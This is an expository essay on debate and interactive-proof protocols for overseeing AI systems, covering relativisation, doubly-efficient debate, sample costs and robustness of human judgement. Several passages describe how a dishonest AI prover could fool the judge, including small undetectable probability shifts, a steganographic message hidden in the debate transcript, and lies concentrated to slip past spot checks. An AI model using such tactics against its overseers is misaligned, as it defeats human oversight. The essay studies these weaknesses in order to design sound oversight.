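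UK AISI thinks it unlikely that cooperating provers could reach PSPACE with an oracle, but leaves the question open. Ordinary isolated provers cannot do so with the oracle that Fortnow and colleagues built, because the problem they fail on is in coNP and therefore in PSPACE.

A reader asked whether a dishonest prover in the RE protocols could keep the judge busy forever by producing longer and longer pointers. Irving replied that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial bound, even though the provers may need unlimited time to prepare. He added that in the version with competing provers, a dishonest prover cannot make an honest one do much more work than it would against an honest opponent.

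### Should AI safety ignore results that don't relativise?

UK AISI concludes that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving writes more bluntly that interactive proof schemes are "only interesting if they relativize". Guan and colleagues add a reason that doesn't depend on human judges, which is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have. A theorem that holds for every oracle still holds if one of those capabilities works like a black box.

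UK AISI presents the rule as a heuristic with several exceptions. It gives no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and it would welcome an application that broke the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule applies only where the judge is a person or something equally hard to formalise. Where a program can check the answer, sum-check and related protocols are available. Chen and colleagues describe one such case, the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which are trained to give an interactive proof with each answer. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, for instance because giving everyone the same oracle doesn't represent the limits of the AI systems' own intuition.

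The oracles used in the proofs are a further reason for caution. Charles Bennett and John Gill had suggested that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one, and the results on interactive proofs are a counterexample. Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed this in the first place, because a random oracle contains a vast amount of information with no pattern, and theorists can design problems that exploit it. A lawyer's opinions are not random in this way. The separations prove that no single-prover protocol works for every possible standard of judgement, but they leave open whether one could work for hers.

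### Checking an ordinary contract

The separations above involve 2ⁿ possible questions, but a contract has perhaps 10,000 passages, and a polynomial-time judge could ask the lawyer about every one. The practical question is whether the judge can manage with far fewer queries.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a limit on succinct arguments for computations that query a random oracle (ROM stands for "random oracle model"). An argument only has to be sound against cheating provers with limited computing power, and it is succinct if checking it takes much less work than running the computation. For a computation of t steps that makes no oracle queries, known succinct arguments let the judge finish in time that grows only as a power of log t. When the computation can query a random oracle, some computations of t steps require the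 judge to make a number of queries proportional to t. The judge might reduce that number by a constant factor, but not to a fraction of t that shrinks towards zero as t grows. This holds even if the argument is very long and the judge has plenty of time to read it.

To see why, suppose the task is to say whether the lawyer would approve an odd number of the 10,000 passages, and the judge makes only 100 queries. Assume an honest prover convinces the judge of a true answer at least two-thirds of the time.

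1. A cheating prover picks one passage at random and pretends that the lawyer's answer to it is the opposite of what it really is. This makes the false answer look true.
2. In every other respect, the cheater follows the honest prover's instructions.
3. The judge has only a 1% chance of asking the lawyer about that passage. Otherwise the conversation is the same as an honest one would be if her answer really were the opposite.
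4. With a random oracle, the opposite answer is just as likely as the real one. So the cheater succeeds in at least about 66% of cases, far above the one in three that soundness allows.

The cheater does hardly any more work than the honest prover, so limiting cheaters' computing power doesn't help, although it makes succinct arguments possible for some other kinds of oracle. Letting the judge question the prover over many rounds doesn't help either, because the judge still makes too few queries to notice one changed answer.

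Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit on the length of the argument when the prover has to find something. Suppose the prover claims that some 1,000-bit contract would pass 1,000 separate checks by the lawyer, but may send only 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages. Even if the judge makes a million queries after reading one, the queries it could make across all possible messages cover at most about 2¹²⁰ places. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate contracts, so for nearly all of them, the judge would behave the same whether or not they passed the checks. In general, the prover's message has to be proportional in length to the thing it claims to have found, and allowing the judge many more queries doesn't change this.

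Barbara and colleagues point out in slides on the result that two simple methods come close to these limits. The judge can run the whole computation alone, or the prover can send everything it has found. For an arbitrary computation with a random oracle, a single prover can offer essentially nothing better than these methods.

When Bob debates Alice, the judge needs only one query to the lawyer to settle the question about 10,000 passages. The debate works like the earlier one about the number of ones in a file, with the lawyer's answers in place of the file's bits. Bob points to one place in Alice's running record, and the judge asks the lawyer about only the passage recorded there.

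The lower bound also depends on the outcome changing when a single answer changes. Otherwise, the cheater could not make a false answer look true by misrepresenting one passage. Protocols for computations that are less sensitive to single answers avoid the bound.

### If the oracle came with a polynomial

In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson ask what happens if the judge can query a low-degree extension of the oracle. This is a polynomial of low degree in each variable that matches the oracle on all the oracle's inputs and is also defined everywhere else. Roughly, they say that a theorem placing one class inside another algebrises if it still holds when programs for the smaller class can query the oracle and programs for the larger class can also query its extension.

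The results for one prover and for isolated provers both algebrise. For any oracle, a judge who can query its extension can settle every problem in PSPACE relative to the original oracle with one prover, and every problem in NEXP relative to that oracle with isolated provers. Sum-check changes only at its final step. Before that, the judge just compares the prover's polynomials with one another. The judge then queries the extension at (5, 7), gets 78 and finishes as before.

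The definition gives the extension to only one of the two classes because Aaronson and Wigderson do not know how to prove that one prover would still reach PSPACE if PSPACE programs could query the extension too. Those programs might use its values in ways that ignore its structure as a polynomial. Fortnow had earlier given both sides the same oracle. He starts from any set of yes-or-no answers and builds an oracle that contains polynomial extensions of its own contents. Relative to such an oracle, one prover reaches exactly PSPACE.

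Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, object that the general notion of algebrisation is undefined for most types of statement, and that combining two algebrising results might produce one that doesn't algebrise. The theorems about provers with an extended oracle don't depend on how these objections are resolved.

### Whether human judgement has such structure

If an extension has degree at most one in each variable, a single query at the point where every variable is 1/2 reveals how many real cases get a yes, which no question to a real lawyer could do. In the example with two clauses, x + y − xy equals 3/4 at (1/2, 1/2), and multiplying by the four possible contracts gives 3, the number the lawyer accepts. With 100 optional clauses, one query would count the acceptable contracts among 2¹⁰⁰ versions, without any prover.

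The assumption is more reasonable for a database. Chen and colleagues note that a standard method turns any database of yes-or-no entries into a low-degree polynomial. But as the formula for (5, 7) shows, each extra value may depend on every entry, so computing it can require the whole database. Nobody has a complete table of a lawyer's answers to every passage she might read. If the prover supplied the extra values instead, the judge would have to check them against her real answers, and for an arbitrary standard the lower bound would apply again.

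Human judgement also lacks the property that makes extensions useful, since a lawyer can change her mind about one passage and still judge all the others exactly as before. In an extension, changing one real answer changes the fitted polynomial at almost every extra point, so a few random queries can detect a change anywhere. Barbara and colleagues therefore cannot extend their proof to low-degree oracles, because altering a single answer no longer gives another low-degree oracle.

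The judge's answers may have some other useful structure, since people tend to judge similar cases alike. Barbara and colleagues arrange oracles on a scale by how hard they are to predict. The scale runs from random oracles, for which succinct arguments are impossible, to oracles that a program can easily learn, where the verifier can learn the oracle and then use an ordinary succinct argument. Low-degree random oracles lie in between. They allow succinct arguments against cheaters with limited computing time, but Barbara and colleagues conjecture that none exist against cheaters who are limited only in the number of queries. Nobody has a general test for which oracles allow succinct arguments, so nobody knows how predictable a person's judgement would have to be.

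Chen and colleagues see their protocol for low-degree oracles as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a model could predict the lawyer's answers, a judge could apply sum-check to it, because the model is a program rather than a black box. The protocol would then establish what the model predicts the lawyer would say. If that prediction is wrong for a passage that decides the outcome, a prover can convince the judge of a false claim while following the protocol.

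## When the provers are limited too

The theorems on PSPACE, NEXP and RE assume provers that can compute anything. Real AI systems can't, and the effect depends on which prover is limited. If an honest prover is too weak to work out its messages, the judge can settle fewer problems. If only the cheating prover is weak, the judge can use tests that a stronger cheater would pass, so it can check more claims with little computation. Developers usually train Alice and Bob from the same model, so in practice both effects occur together.

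### Simulating the honest debate

Suppose honest Alice, honest Bob and the judge are all programs that run in polynomial time and may toss coins. If the true answer to a question is yes, honest Alice has at least a two-thirds chance of beating any opponent, including honest Bob. If the true answer is no, honest Bob has at least a two-thirds chance of beating any opponent, including honest Alice. So anyone can find the answer by running the three programs together on one computer and seeing who wins most often, with enough runs to make the chance of error tiny.

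The whole simulation takes polynomial time, so the problem was already in BPP, the class of problems that a coin-tossing program can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If none of the programs tosses coins, the problem was already in P. The same argument applies to a single prover, because soundness covers every prover, including one that follows the honest instructions on a false claim. It also applies to cross-examination, because the simulator can run as many copies of Alice as it needs. If the honest parties must run in polynomial time, none of these protocols can settle a problem that the judge could not have solved alone with more time, still polynomial, however powerful the cheaters are.

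A debate can still reduce the judge's workload. Simulating the debate about the 10,000-passage contract requires asking the lawyer about every passage, while the judge of the real debate asks about only one.

### What the simulator may not have

The simulator needs everything the honest provers use. Alice may hold a witness, information that makes a "yes" answer easy to check, such as a completed Sudoku grid. With the witness she runs in polynomial time, whereas a simulator without it may face an exponential search. Debates of this kind can settle problems in NP, and in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. Bob doesn't need a witness, because if the claim is false, any witness Alice writes down fails the check somewhere, and Bob can run the check and point to the failure.

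Trained knowledge works in a similar way. A network's weights come from a single very large computation, and a judge without the weights can't run the debaters. In complexity terms, the weights act as an advice string, so the collapse is to P with advice instead of BPP. The developers have the weights and could run both models and read off the result. But this gives the right answer only if both models follow the honest instructions, and developers use debate in training because they can't assume that.

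A judge who also can't assume good play is limited to NP, the class that Irving and colleagues give for direct judging. If a transcript alone establishes that the answer is yes, however badly Bob argued, then Alice could have written the whole transcript herself, including Bob's lines, and submitted it as a short proof. The prime-counting debate gives no such proof, because a transcript that Alice wins settles only whether one number is prime. The exception is a judge who can use sum-check, which needs no opponent.

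### How hard an honest prover has to work

In sum-check, an honest prover has to add up a polynomial's values over all settings of the variables. With 100 variables that is about 2¹⁰⁰ values, so the prover needs exponential time, although polynomial memory is enough. No other protocol can let honest provers run in polynomial time for all of PSPACE unless every problem in PSPACE is also in BPP.

Even a coNP claim, such as that a formula has no satisfying assignment, takes a lot of computation to prove this way. The known protocols need a prover who can count satisfying assignments, and nobody knows whether a prover who can only tell if one exists would be enough. In a debate, Bob needs to find only one satisfying assignment to refute the claim. The isolated provers for NEXP have to encode an exponentially long witness, which takes exponential time even if someone gives them the witness.

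In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum set a more modest goal in a paper on "interactive proofs for muggles". They considered a weak device that hands a polynomial-time computation to an untrusted server. The server should do only polynomial work, and the device should do much less work than running the computation itself would take. Protocols with both properties are called doubly efficient.

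Their protocol arranges the computation as a circuit in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer below. The server claims a value for the output. Each sum-check then turns a claim about one layer into a claim about a single random point in the polynomial for the layer below. The last claim is about the original input, and the device can check it alone. For a circuit with a thousand layers of a million gates each, a sum-check takes about 40 rounds, so the device needs roughly 40,000 short rounds to check a billion gates. The saving shrinks as the circuit gets deeper, and it disappears when every step of the computation depends on the one before.

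In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave a protocol for many such computations, provided they use little memory. The prover sends snapshots of the memory at several moments, much as Alice sends a midpoint in the halving debate. The protocol has no Bob to say which stretch between snapshots is false, and checking one at random would probably miss it. So they devised a way to check all the stretches together with much less work than checking each one separately. The protocol needs a constant number of messages, and the verifier's time is close to the length of the input when the memory is small enough.

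The same task is much simpler with an opponent. For a computation that uses S bits of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a verifier with one prover needs about S² time, and they describe reducing this to about S as an open problem. Debate already achieves about S, and it also works when the computation involves consulting a lawyer, which neither single-prover protocol allows.

### Doubly-efficient debate

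Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define a debate protocol by three programs, one each for honest Alice, honest Bob and the judge. They measure the running times of the honest provers and the judge, and the number of times the judge queries the oracle. The side arguing for the true answer must win with a fixed probability above one half against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing time. The protocol therefore requires only the honest side to be efficient, which makes precise the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

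A debate is doubly efficient if the honest provers run in polynomial time and the judge's time is at most proportional to the length of the question and of a single oracle query. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the question's length, and is ideally constant.

Suppose first that the lawyer always gives the same answer to the same question. The disputed computation is a program M that runs for T steps, consults the lawyer along the way and uses S bits of memory. The halving debate then works unchanged. Honest Alice runs M once and reads every midpoint from her record. Honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, and because the stretch halves every time, his reruns add up to fewer than 2T steps. If T is about a billion and S is a million bits, the judge's program reads about 30 snapshots, or 30 million bits. It then checks one step, asking the lawyer at most one question.

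Cross-examination removes the dependence on memory, because Alice commits to the complete record of the run and the judge reads only the entries for the one step that Bob disputes. In a run of a billion steps, an entry's address takes 30 bits. If the disputed step is a question about a passage of 10,000 bits, the judge's program does about 300,000 elementary operations, and the lawyer reads one passage.

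The following table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, where l is the length of an oracle query. K measures how sensitive the program is to small changes in the lawyer's answers, as explained below.

| Protocol | Honest provers' time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving debate, consistent oracle | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination, consistent oracle | T log T | l log T | Constant |
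| Cross-examination, varying oracle | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Both cross-examination protocols also work when Alice supplies a witness. For example, she might propose a plan and a step-by-step argument that it will work. M is then the procedure a person would use to check the argument, and Bob disputes one step of that check.

All these results require a record that a person could in principle have checked in full. If a model reaches a correct answer but can't write out such a record, the theorems don't apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that with unlimited provers and no such record, debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which a liar can produce quickly but an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute.

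### When the lawyer's answers vary

Real people are less consistent. The same lawyer may approve a passage on Monday and reject it on Friday, and two lawyers may disagree. Bob can't prove Alice wrong by pointing to one answer that differs from hers, because honest answers differ too. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state probabilities. The debate builds up the record of M's run one bit at a time:

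1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. If the next bit is the lawyer's answer to a question, p is Alice's estimate of how often the lawyer would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1. Each supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
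3. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts the question to the lawyer many times and compares the share of yeses with p. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins if they aren't.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the record is the verdict.

The random number in step 2 is fair as long as one of the two debaters picks fairly. The debaters send their requests to separate copies of each other, as in cross-examination, to keep each number secret from the other side.

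One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires judgement. Alice excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

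During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and only the judge's queries take up human time. After training, no people take part, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### Small errors that add up

Alice could cheat by shifting every probability slightly in her favour, by too little for the judge to detect, and the shifts might add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires that small changes in the oracle have little effect on M's output. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities of returning yes by at most ε changes the probability that M outputs yes by at most Kε.

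A program that picks one passage at random and repeats the lawyer's verdict has K = 1. A program that approves a contract only if she approves all 10,000 passages is far more sensitive. The contract always passes if she is certain to approve each passage, but it passes only 37% of the time if her chance of approving each one falls to 99.99%. A change of 0.0001 in the oracle's approval probability changes the program's by 0.63, so K is at least 6,300.

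K never has to be much larger than T, but the judge's queries grow with K², so the protocol saves work only when K is well below √T. The all-passages program doesn't meet this condition unless it runs for many millions of steps. Whoever writes the instructions can fix this by having M ask about each passage a hundred times and take the majority answer. If the lawyer approves a good passage 90% of the time, lowering that to 89% almost never changes the majority, and K falls below 10. The debaters answer the extra questions from their own predictions.

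The protocol sets d = 150K and lets Alice's stated probability differ from the judge's estimate by up to 1/(4d). Her undetected shifts can then change the outcome by at most about K/d, or 1/150. If she shifts a probability by much more than the tolerance, honest Bob notices and stops the debate, and the judge almost certainly confirms his objection. The honest side therefore wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1% by repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result.

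### Twenty million opinions

When Bob objects, the judge draws r = 192 d² log 100 samples. Even for K = 1, the most favourable of these cases, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600. In the caffeine example, Alice wins only if the share of raters who see the flaw falls between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Measuring a share that precisely takes

192 × 150² × log 100 ≈ 19.9 million

samples with natural logarithms, which the proof uses. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the same constants but declare base-two logarithms, which gives 28.7 million.

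At a minute per opinion, 19.9 million opinions would take one person about 166 working years. Asking about each of the contract's 10,000 passages a hundred times would require only a million opinions, so the protocol takes the judge about twenty times as long as doing everything by hand. It saves human time only on computations that would otherwise need more than 20 million opinions. The theorem guarantees that the judge's workload stops growing with T, but that workload may still be too large to be practical.

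Much of this comes from a generous choice of constants. The same proof works with d = 10K, which reduces the samples for K = 1 to about 88,000. The honest side then wins only 52% to 54% of debates instead of 60%, so the judge has to repeat the debate more often, which offsets part of the reduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean version where the two conflict. With any choice of constants, the number of opinions the judge needs still grows with the inverse square of the error size, so detecting an error half as large takes four times as many opinions.

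The honest debaters do even more work, because they have to estimate every probability accurately, not just the disputed one. For a run of a million steps with K = 1, the formula requires about 80 million samples per step, or 80 trillion in all. This is polynomial and uses machine time instead of human time, but it seems impractical for training a model.

Holland and colleagues found that Alice can also use the tolerance to hide a message in the transcript. She shifts her probabilities up or down by less than Bob would object to, following a pattern that depends on some fact unrelated to the question. She still wins, and the verdict is still correct. Each shift discloses very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to have Bob look for discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits how much Alice can disclose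 but gives the judge more work.

### Tests that only a powerful cheater could pass

The protocols above protect the judge from cheaters with unlimited computing power. If the judge can assume that cheaters are limited, a single prover can offer much shorter proofs. Joe Kilian showed how in 1992 using a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one of, say, 256 bits. Two different strings with the same hash form a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are far more long strings than short ones, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time.

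Kilian's protocol also needs the PCP theorem, which concerns probabilistically checkable proofs. Any written proof that a program can check has a longer version in which errors are spread out, so that a check of a few random bits has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Three bits per check are enough to catch a false claim about half the time. The longer version could be far too long to send, and Alice could cheat if she were free to choose each bit after hearing which ones the judge wants. The protocol prevents this as follows:

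1. Alice writes out the long version of her proof. She hashes it in small blocks, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. She sends the judge the root.
2. The judge picks random places in the proof and asks for the bits there.
3. Alice sends those bits, together with the hashes that connect each of them to the root.
4. The judge recomputes the root from what she sent, and checks that it matches and that the bits pass the test.

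Suppose the long proof has 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, and Alice sends about 40 hashes of 256 bits with each bit she reveals. A hundred checks of three bits each require Alice to send about 3 million bits, less than half a megabyte, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing all of them. To change a bit after sending the root, Alice would have to find a hash collision, so the root forces a single prover to answer from a fixed table, as isolation does with two provers.

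In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for Alice and the judge to exchange messages. Alice hashes the root to choose the places the judge would have asked about, then sends everything as one short document that anyone can check. A cheater can now make small changes to a false proof and hash it again until the chosen places happen to look right. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, this would take about a thousand attempts, so the proof needs enough checks to make that chance negligible, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, at which no realistic cheater would succeed.

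Limiting only the cheating prover shortens the proof and also lets the judge check harder claims. A polynomial-time judge can use Kilian's method to check exponentially long proofs, so a single prover can prove claims in NEXP, compared with only PSPACE when the judge has to guard against unlimited cheaters. The honest prover still needs exponential time for the NEXP claims. If it has to run in polynomial time, the collapse applies again, except where it holds a witness, and the benefit is again that the judge has to read very little.

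These guarantees depend on unproved assumptions. Kilian's guarantee requires hash functions whose collisions no efficient program can find, and no such functions would exist if P equalled NP. Micali's analysis goes further and treats the hash function as a random oracle. Cryptographers have since constructed artificial protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function, so the analysis is strong evidence that a real system is secure, but not a proof. Neither method helps with the lawyer's opinions, because the PCP theorem, like sum-check, needs a standard that the judge can write down.

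### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Cryptographic assumptions are conjectures that certain problems are hard. So was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 and AI systems refuted in October 2026. According to ETH, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that every program for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables per clause, needs at least 2^(δn) steps on some inputs with n variables.

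Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent, divided by n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. The algorithm uses no randomness, and it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and a Lean proof confirms the result. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, under the heading "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false".

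OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions, works for any fixed clause length and needs only polynomial memory. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the exponent in OpenAI's manuscript is proportional to n log log n/√log n, and the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. The improvement over δn arrives so slowly that, even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for 2¹⁰⁰ variables would still be about two-thirds of n.

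The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the manuscript that the faster of its two algorithms tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits and far more than any computer could store. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than brute force above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

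The refutation still removes some limits on checking, because many lower bounds assumed ETH. One limited how short a debate could be. A program can search the tree of all possible debates with c bits in total in about 2^c steps, times the judge's running time. A debate that settled 3-SAT in far fewer than n bits would therefore have given an algorithm that ETH ruled out, and so would a written proof of that length. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad proved a similar bound for single-prover conversations with a coin-tossing judge. These arguments no longer exclude debates somewhat shorter than n bits, though nobody has found one. P ≠ NP would still exclude debates of only about log n bits.

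The honest debaters also have less work to do, in principle. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula, fixing one variable at each split, as they fixed a range of numbers when they counted primes. Alice can now find all her figures in fewer than 2^(δn) steps for any δ, once n is large enough. That is still much more than polynomial time. The collapse and the theorems on PSPACE, NEXP and RE don't rely on ETH, so they still hold.

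Most cryptographic assumptions survive as well. A hash function's circuit has far more gates than inputs, so the extra variables needed to rewrite it as clauses again outweigh the gain. For a circuit with 256 input bits and 100,000 gates, the formula has about 100,000 variables, and trying all 2²⁵⁶ inputs is much faster than trying all assignments to the formula. The same holds at larger sizes for any function whose gate count grows like the square of its input length. The new algorithms do rule out the strong assumption that a function with only a few gates per input bit could take fully exponential time to invert.

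Kilian's protocol makes a much weaker assumption, that no polynomial-time cheater can find collisions. An attack that takes 2^(n/√log n) steps is far from polynomial, so it does not contradict that assumption. Popular AI notes that the refutation does not prove P = NP or automatically break modern encryption.

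## Checking one prover without an honest opponent

When Alice lies in a debate, the judge depends on Bob to be honest and skilled enough to find her mistake. Chen and colleagues object that developers may not have such a Bob. Debate requires two equally capable models, training that gives them the right incentives to argue, and one model that argues for the truth. The last requirement worries them most, because it rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues add that an honest debater amounts to a powerful AI system on the judge's side, and that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

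Barbara and colleagues' lower bound means that, without Bob, a single prover can't save the judge many queries if the oracle is arbitrary and one changed answer can reverse the result. A single-prover protocol therefore needs a different assumption. In 2026 researchers tried four: computations that tolerate wrong answers, oracles with algebraic structure, provers that the judge can restore to an earlier state, and oracles that sign their answers.

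### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is ε-robust if changing any of the oracle's answers, up to a fraction ε of them, leaves its output the same. A rule that approves a contract only if the lawyer accepts all 10,000 passages is fragile, because one changed answer can reverse the verdict. If the rule instead requires her to accept at least 9,000 and she would accept 9,500, reversing the verdict takes 501 changed answers, so for this contract the rule tolerates errors in 5% of the answers.

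Robustness lets the judge rely on spot checks. If a computation is 1%-robust, a prover who claims the wrong verdict must give false answers to more than 1% of the questions. Each random check then misses with probability below 0.99, and t checks all miss with probability below 0.99ᵗ. To expose a false claim with 95% probability, the judge needs

t ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 answers. The number is the same for 10,000 passages or ten million.

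False answers are harder to catch in borderline cases. If the lawyer would accept 8,995 passages, a prover who claims 9,000 needs only five false answers, and 299 checks find at least one of them about 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, and the 9,000-passage rule doesn't meet that requirement if any possible contract falls this close to the threshold. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input at hand, but the judge must have some reason to believe that the case isn't borderline.

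An honest prover can fail by the same arithmetic, because the judge in both groups' protocols rejects at the first mismatch. A model that predicts the lawyer's answers with 99% accuracy would pass all 299 checks only 5% of the time. To pass reliably, it must predict her almost perfectly or consult her on every passage, and she must answer consistently.

### Holding the prover to one record

The judge also needs to know that the prover's record of questions and answers leads to the claimed verdict. When the input alone determines all the questions, Chen and colleagues check this as follows:

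1. The prover runs the computation and keeps the full record.
2. The prover and the judge run an interactive proof of proximity, which tests a long string by reading a few places in it. The test rejects, with high probability, any string that differs in more than a fraction ε of its places from every string with the required property. Here the property is that the record leads to the claimed verdict.
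3. The judge names the places it needs to read, and the prover sends the question and answer at each one.
4. The judge puts those questions to the lawyer and compares her answers with the prover's.
5. The prover shows, using the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, that the computation really asks those questions at those places.

Steps 4 and 5 force the prover to reveal entries from the true record. If the claim is false, the true record leads to the opposite verdict. By robustness, it then differs from any record that would support the claim in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the proximity test rejects.

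Step 5 fails when some questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the lawyer first says which passages limit the company's liability, and a second batch of questions asks how those passages interact. To check that the second batch is right, the judge needs the lawyer's answers to the first, which an ordinary proof can't supply. A second proximity test could show that the new questions follow from some record close to the true one. But there may be many such records, each leading to a different second batch. The prover could choose among them after hearing which places the judge wants to read.

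To fix this, the prover sends a checksum of each batch at the start. A checksum is a short string, designed here so that no two records close to the true one share it. Take four yes-or-no answers, 1, 0, 1, 1, of which the prover may falsify at most one. It sends the sum of the answers, 3, and the sum of each answer times its position, 8. Falsifying the first answer would give 2 and 7, the second 4 and 10, the third 2 and 5, and the fourth 2 and 4. Since all five pairs differ, the checksum commits the prover to one record. If it may falsify up to ρ answers, 2ρ sums of this kind are enough. The prover can still commit to a slightly false record, but the definition of robustness requires that a few false answers leave the verdict unchanged, even after they have altered later questions.

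A more efficient version uses hashing. The prover hashes its record to a single root and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a record that matches the root and leads to the verdict. This check uses the claimed answers instead of asking the lawyer, so it is an ordinary computation and the PCP theorem applies. The judge then opens 2/ε random places in the record and asks the lawyer the questions found there. With ε = 1%, the judge asks 200 questions and misses a false record about 13% of the time. The root fixes the whole record, so the prover needs no checksums, but the guarantee covers only cheaters who can't find hash collisions.

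The resource requirements in the table ignore logarithmic factors, query length and hash size. The computation makes ℓ oracle queries in d batches, its longest chain of steps has length D, and its input has n bits. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^(−σ).

| Setting | Sound against | Judge's queries | Judge's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed by the input | Any cheater | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
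| Robust, questions depend on answers | Any cheater | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with hashing | Polynomial-time cheaters | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time cheaters | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

The term εℓD limits the savings in the first two rows, because the judge's program still does work proportional to a fixed share of the whole computation. But a computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the judge can run the protocol with the smaller figure. This cuts the term to a tenth and multiplies the number of questions for the lawyer by ten.

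### Whether redundancy makes human judgement robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They don't prove this, and list it as an open problem.

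Majority votes remove independent errors. If each of 11 lawyers misjudges a passage 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. But ε-robustness has to hold for the worst possible choice of wrong answers, and a lying prover can concentrate its lies. If a contract must pass on all 10,000 passages and one is bad, a prover facing 11 opinions per passage needs to falsify only 6 answers out of 110,000, a smaller fraction than the one in 10,000 it needed with a single opinion per passage. Adding lawyers doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of lies needed. A rule that every passage must pass could tolerate 1% of wrong answers only if the contract had no more than about 50 passages, and the judge could then ask about each of them. Repetition works better in doubly-efficient debate because an honest Bob limits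 how far Alice can shift any single answer.

Errors that people share are a separate problem. Suppose an unusual clause misleads 90% of lawyers. A majority vote of 11 lawyers would then be wrong 99.97% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often. Spot checks can't reveal the mistake, because the judge compares the prover's answers with the opinions of the same lawyers. The protocol therefore establishes what the lawyers would conclude, even when they are wrong. Rephrasing the question helps only if its wording caused the mistake.

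A robust verdict could survive shared errors if they affected less than a fraction ε of the answers. But in the contract example, an AI system writes the contract and could include enough misleading clauses to exceed that fraction. Redundancy therefore supports the robustness assumption when errors are independent and the task already spreads the verdict over many answers, as votes and averages do. It gives little reason to expect robustness when one passage can decide the outcome or when people make the same mistake.

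### When the oracle is a polynomial

With a low-degree oracle O, there is no limit on how fragile the computation can be. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G encodes the questions to the oracle, with G(1) the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. F encodes the answers, so F(z) should equal O(G(z)) at every point z, including points that match no question. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that these questions and answers lead to the claimed verdict. The judge then picks a random z, learns G(z) and F(z), and queries the oracle once, at G(z), to check that its answer is F(z).

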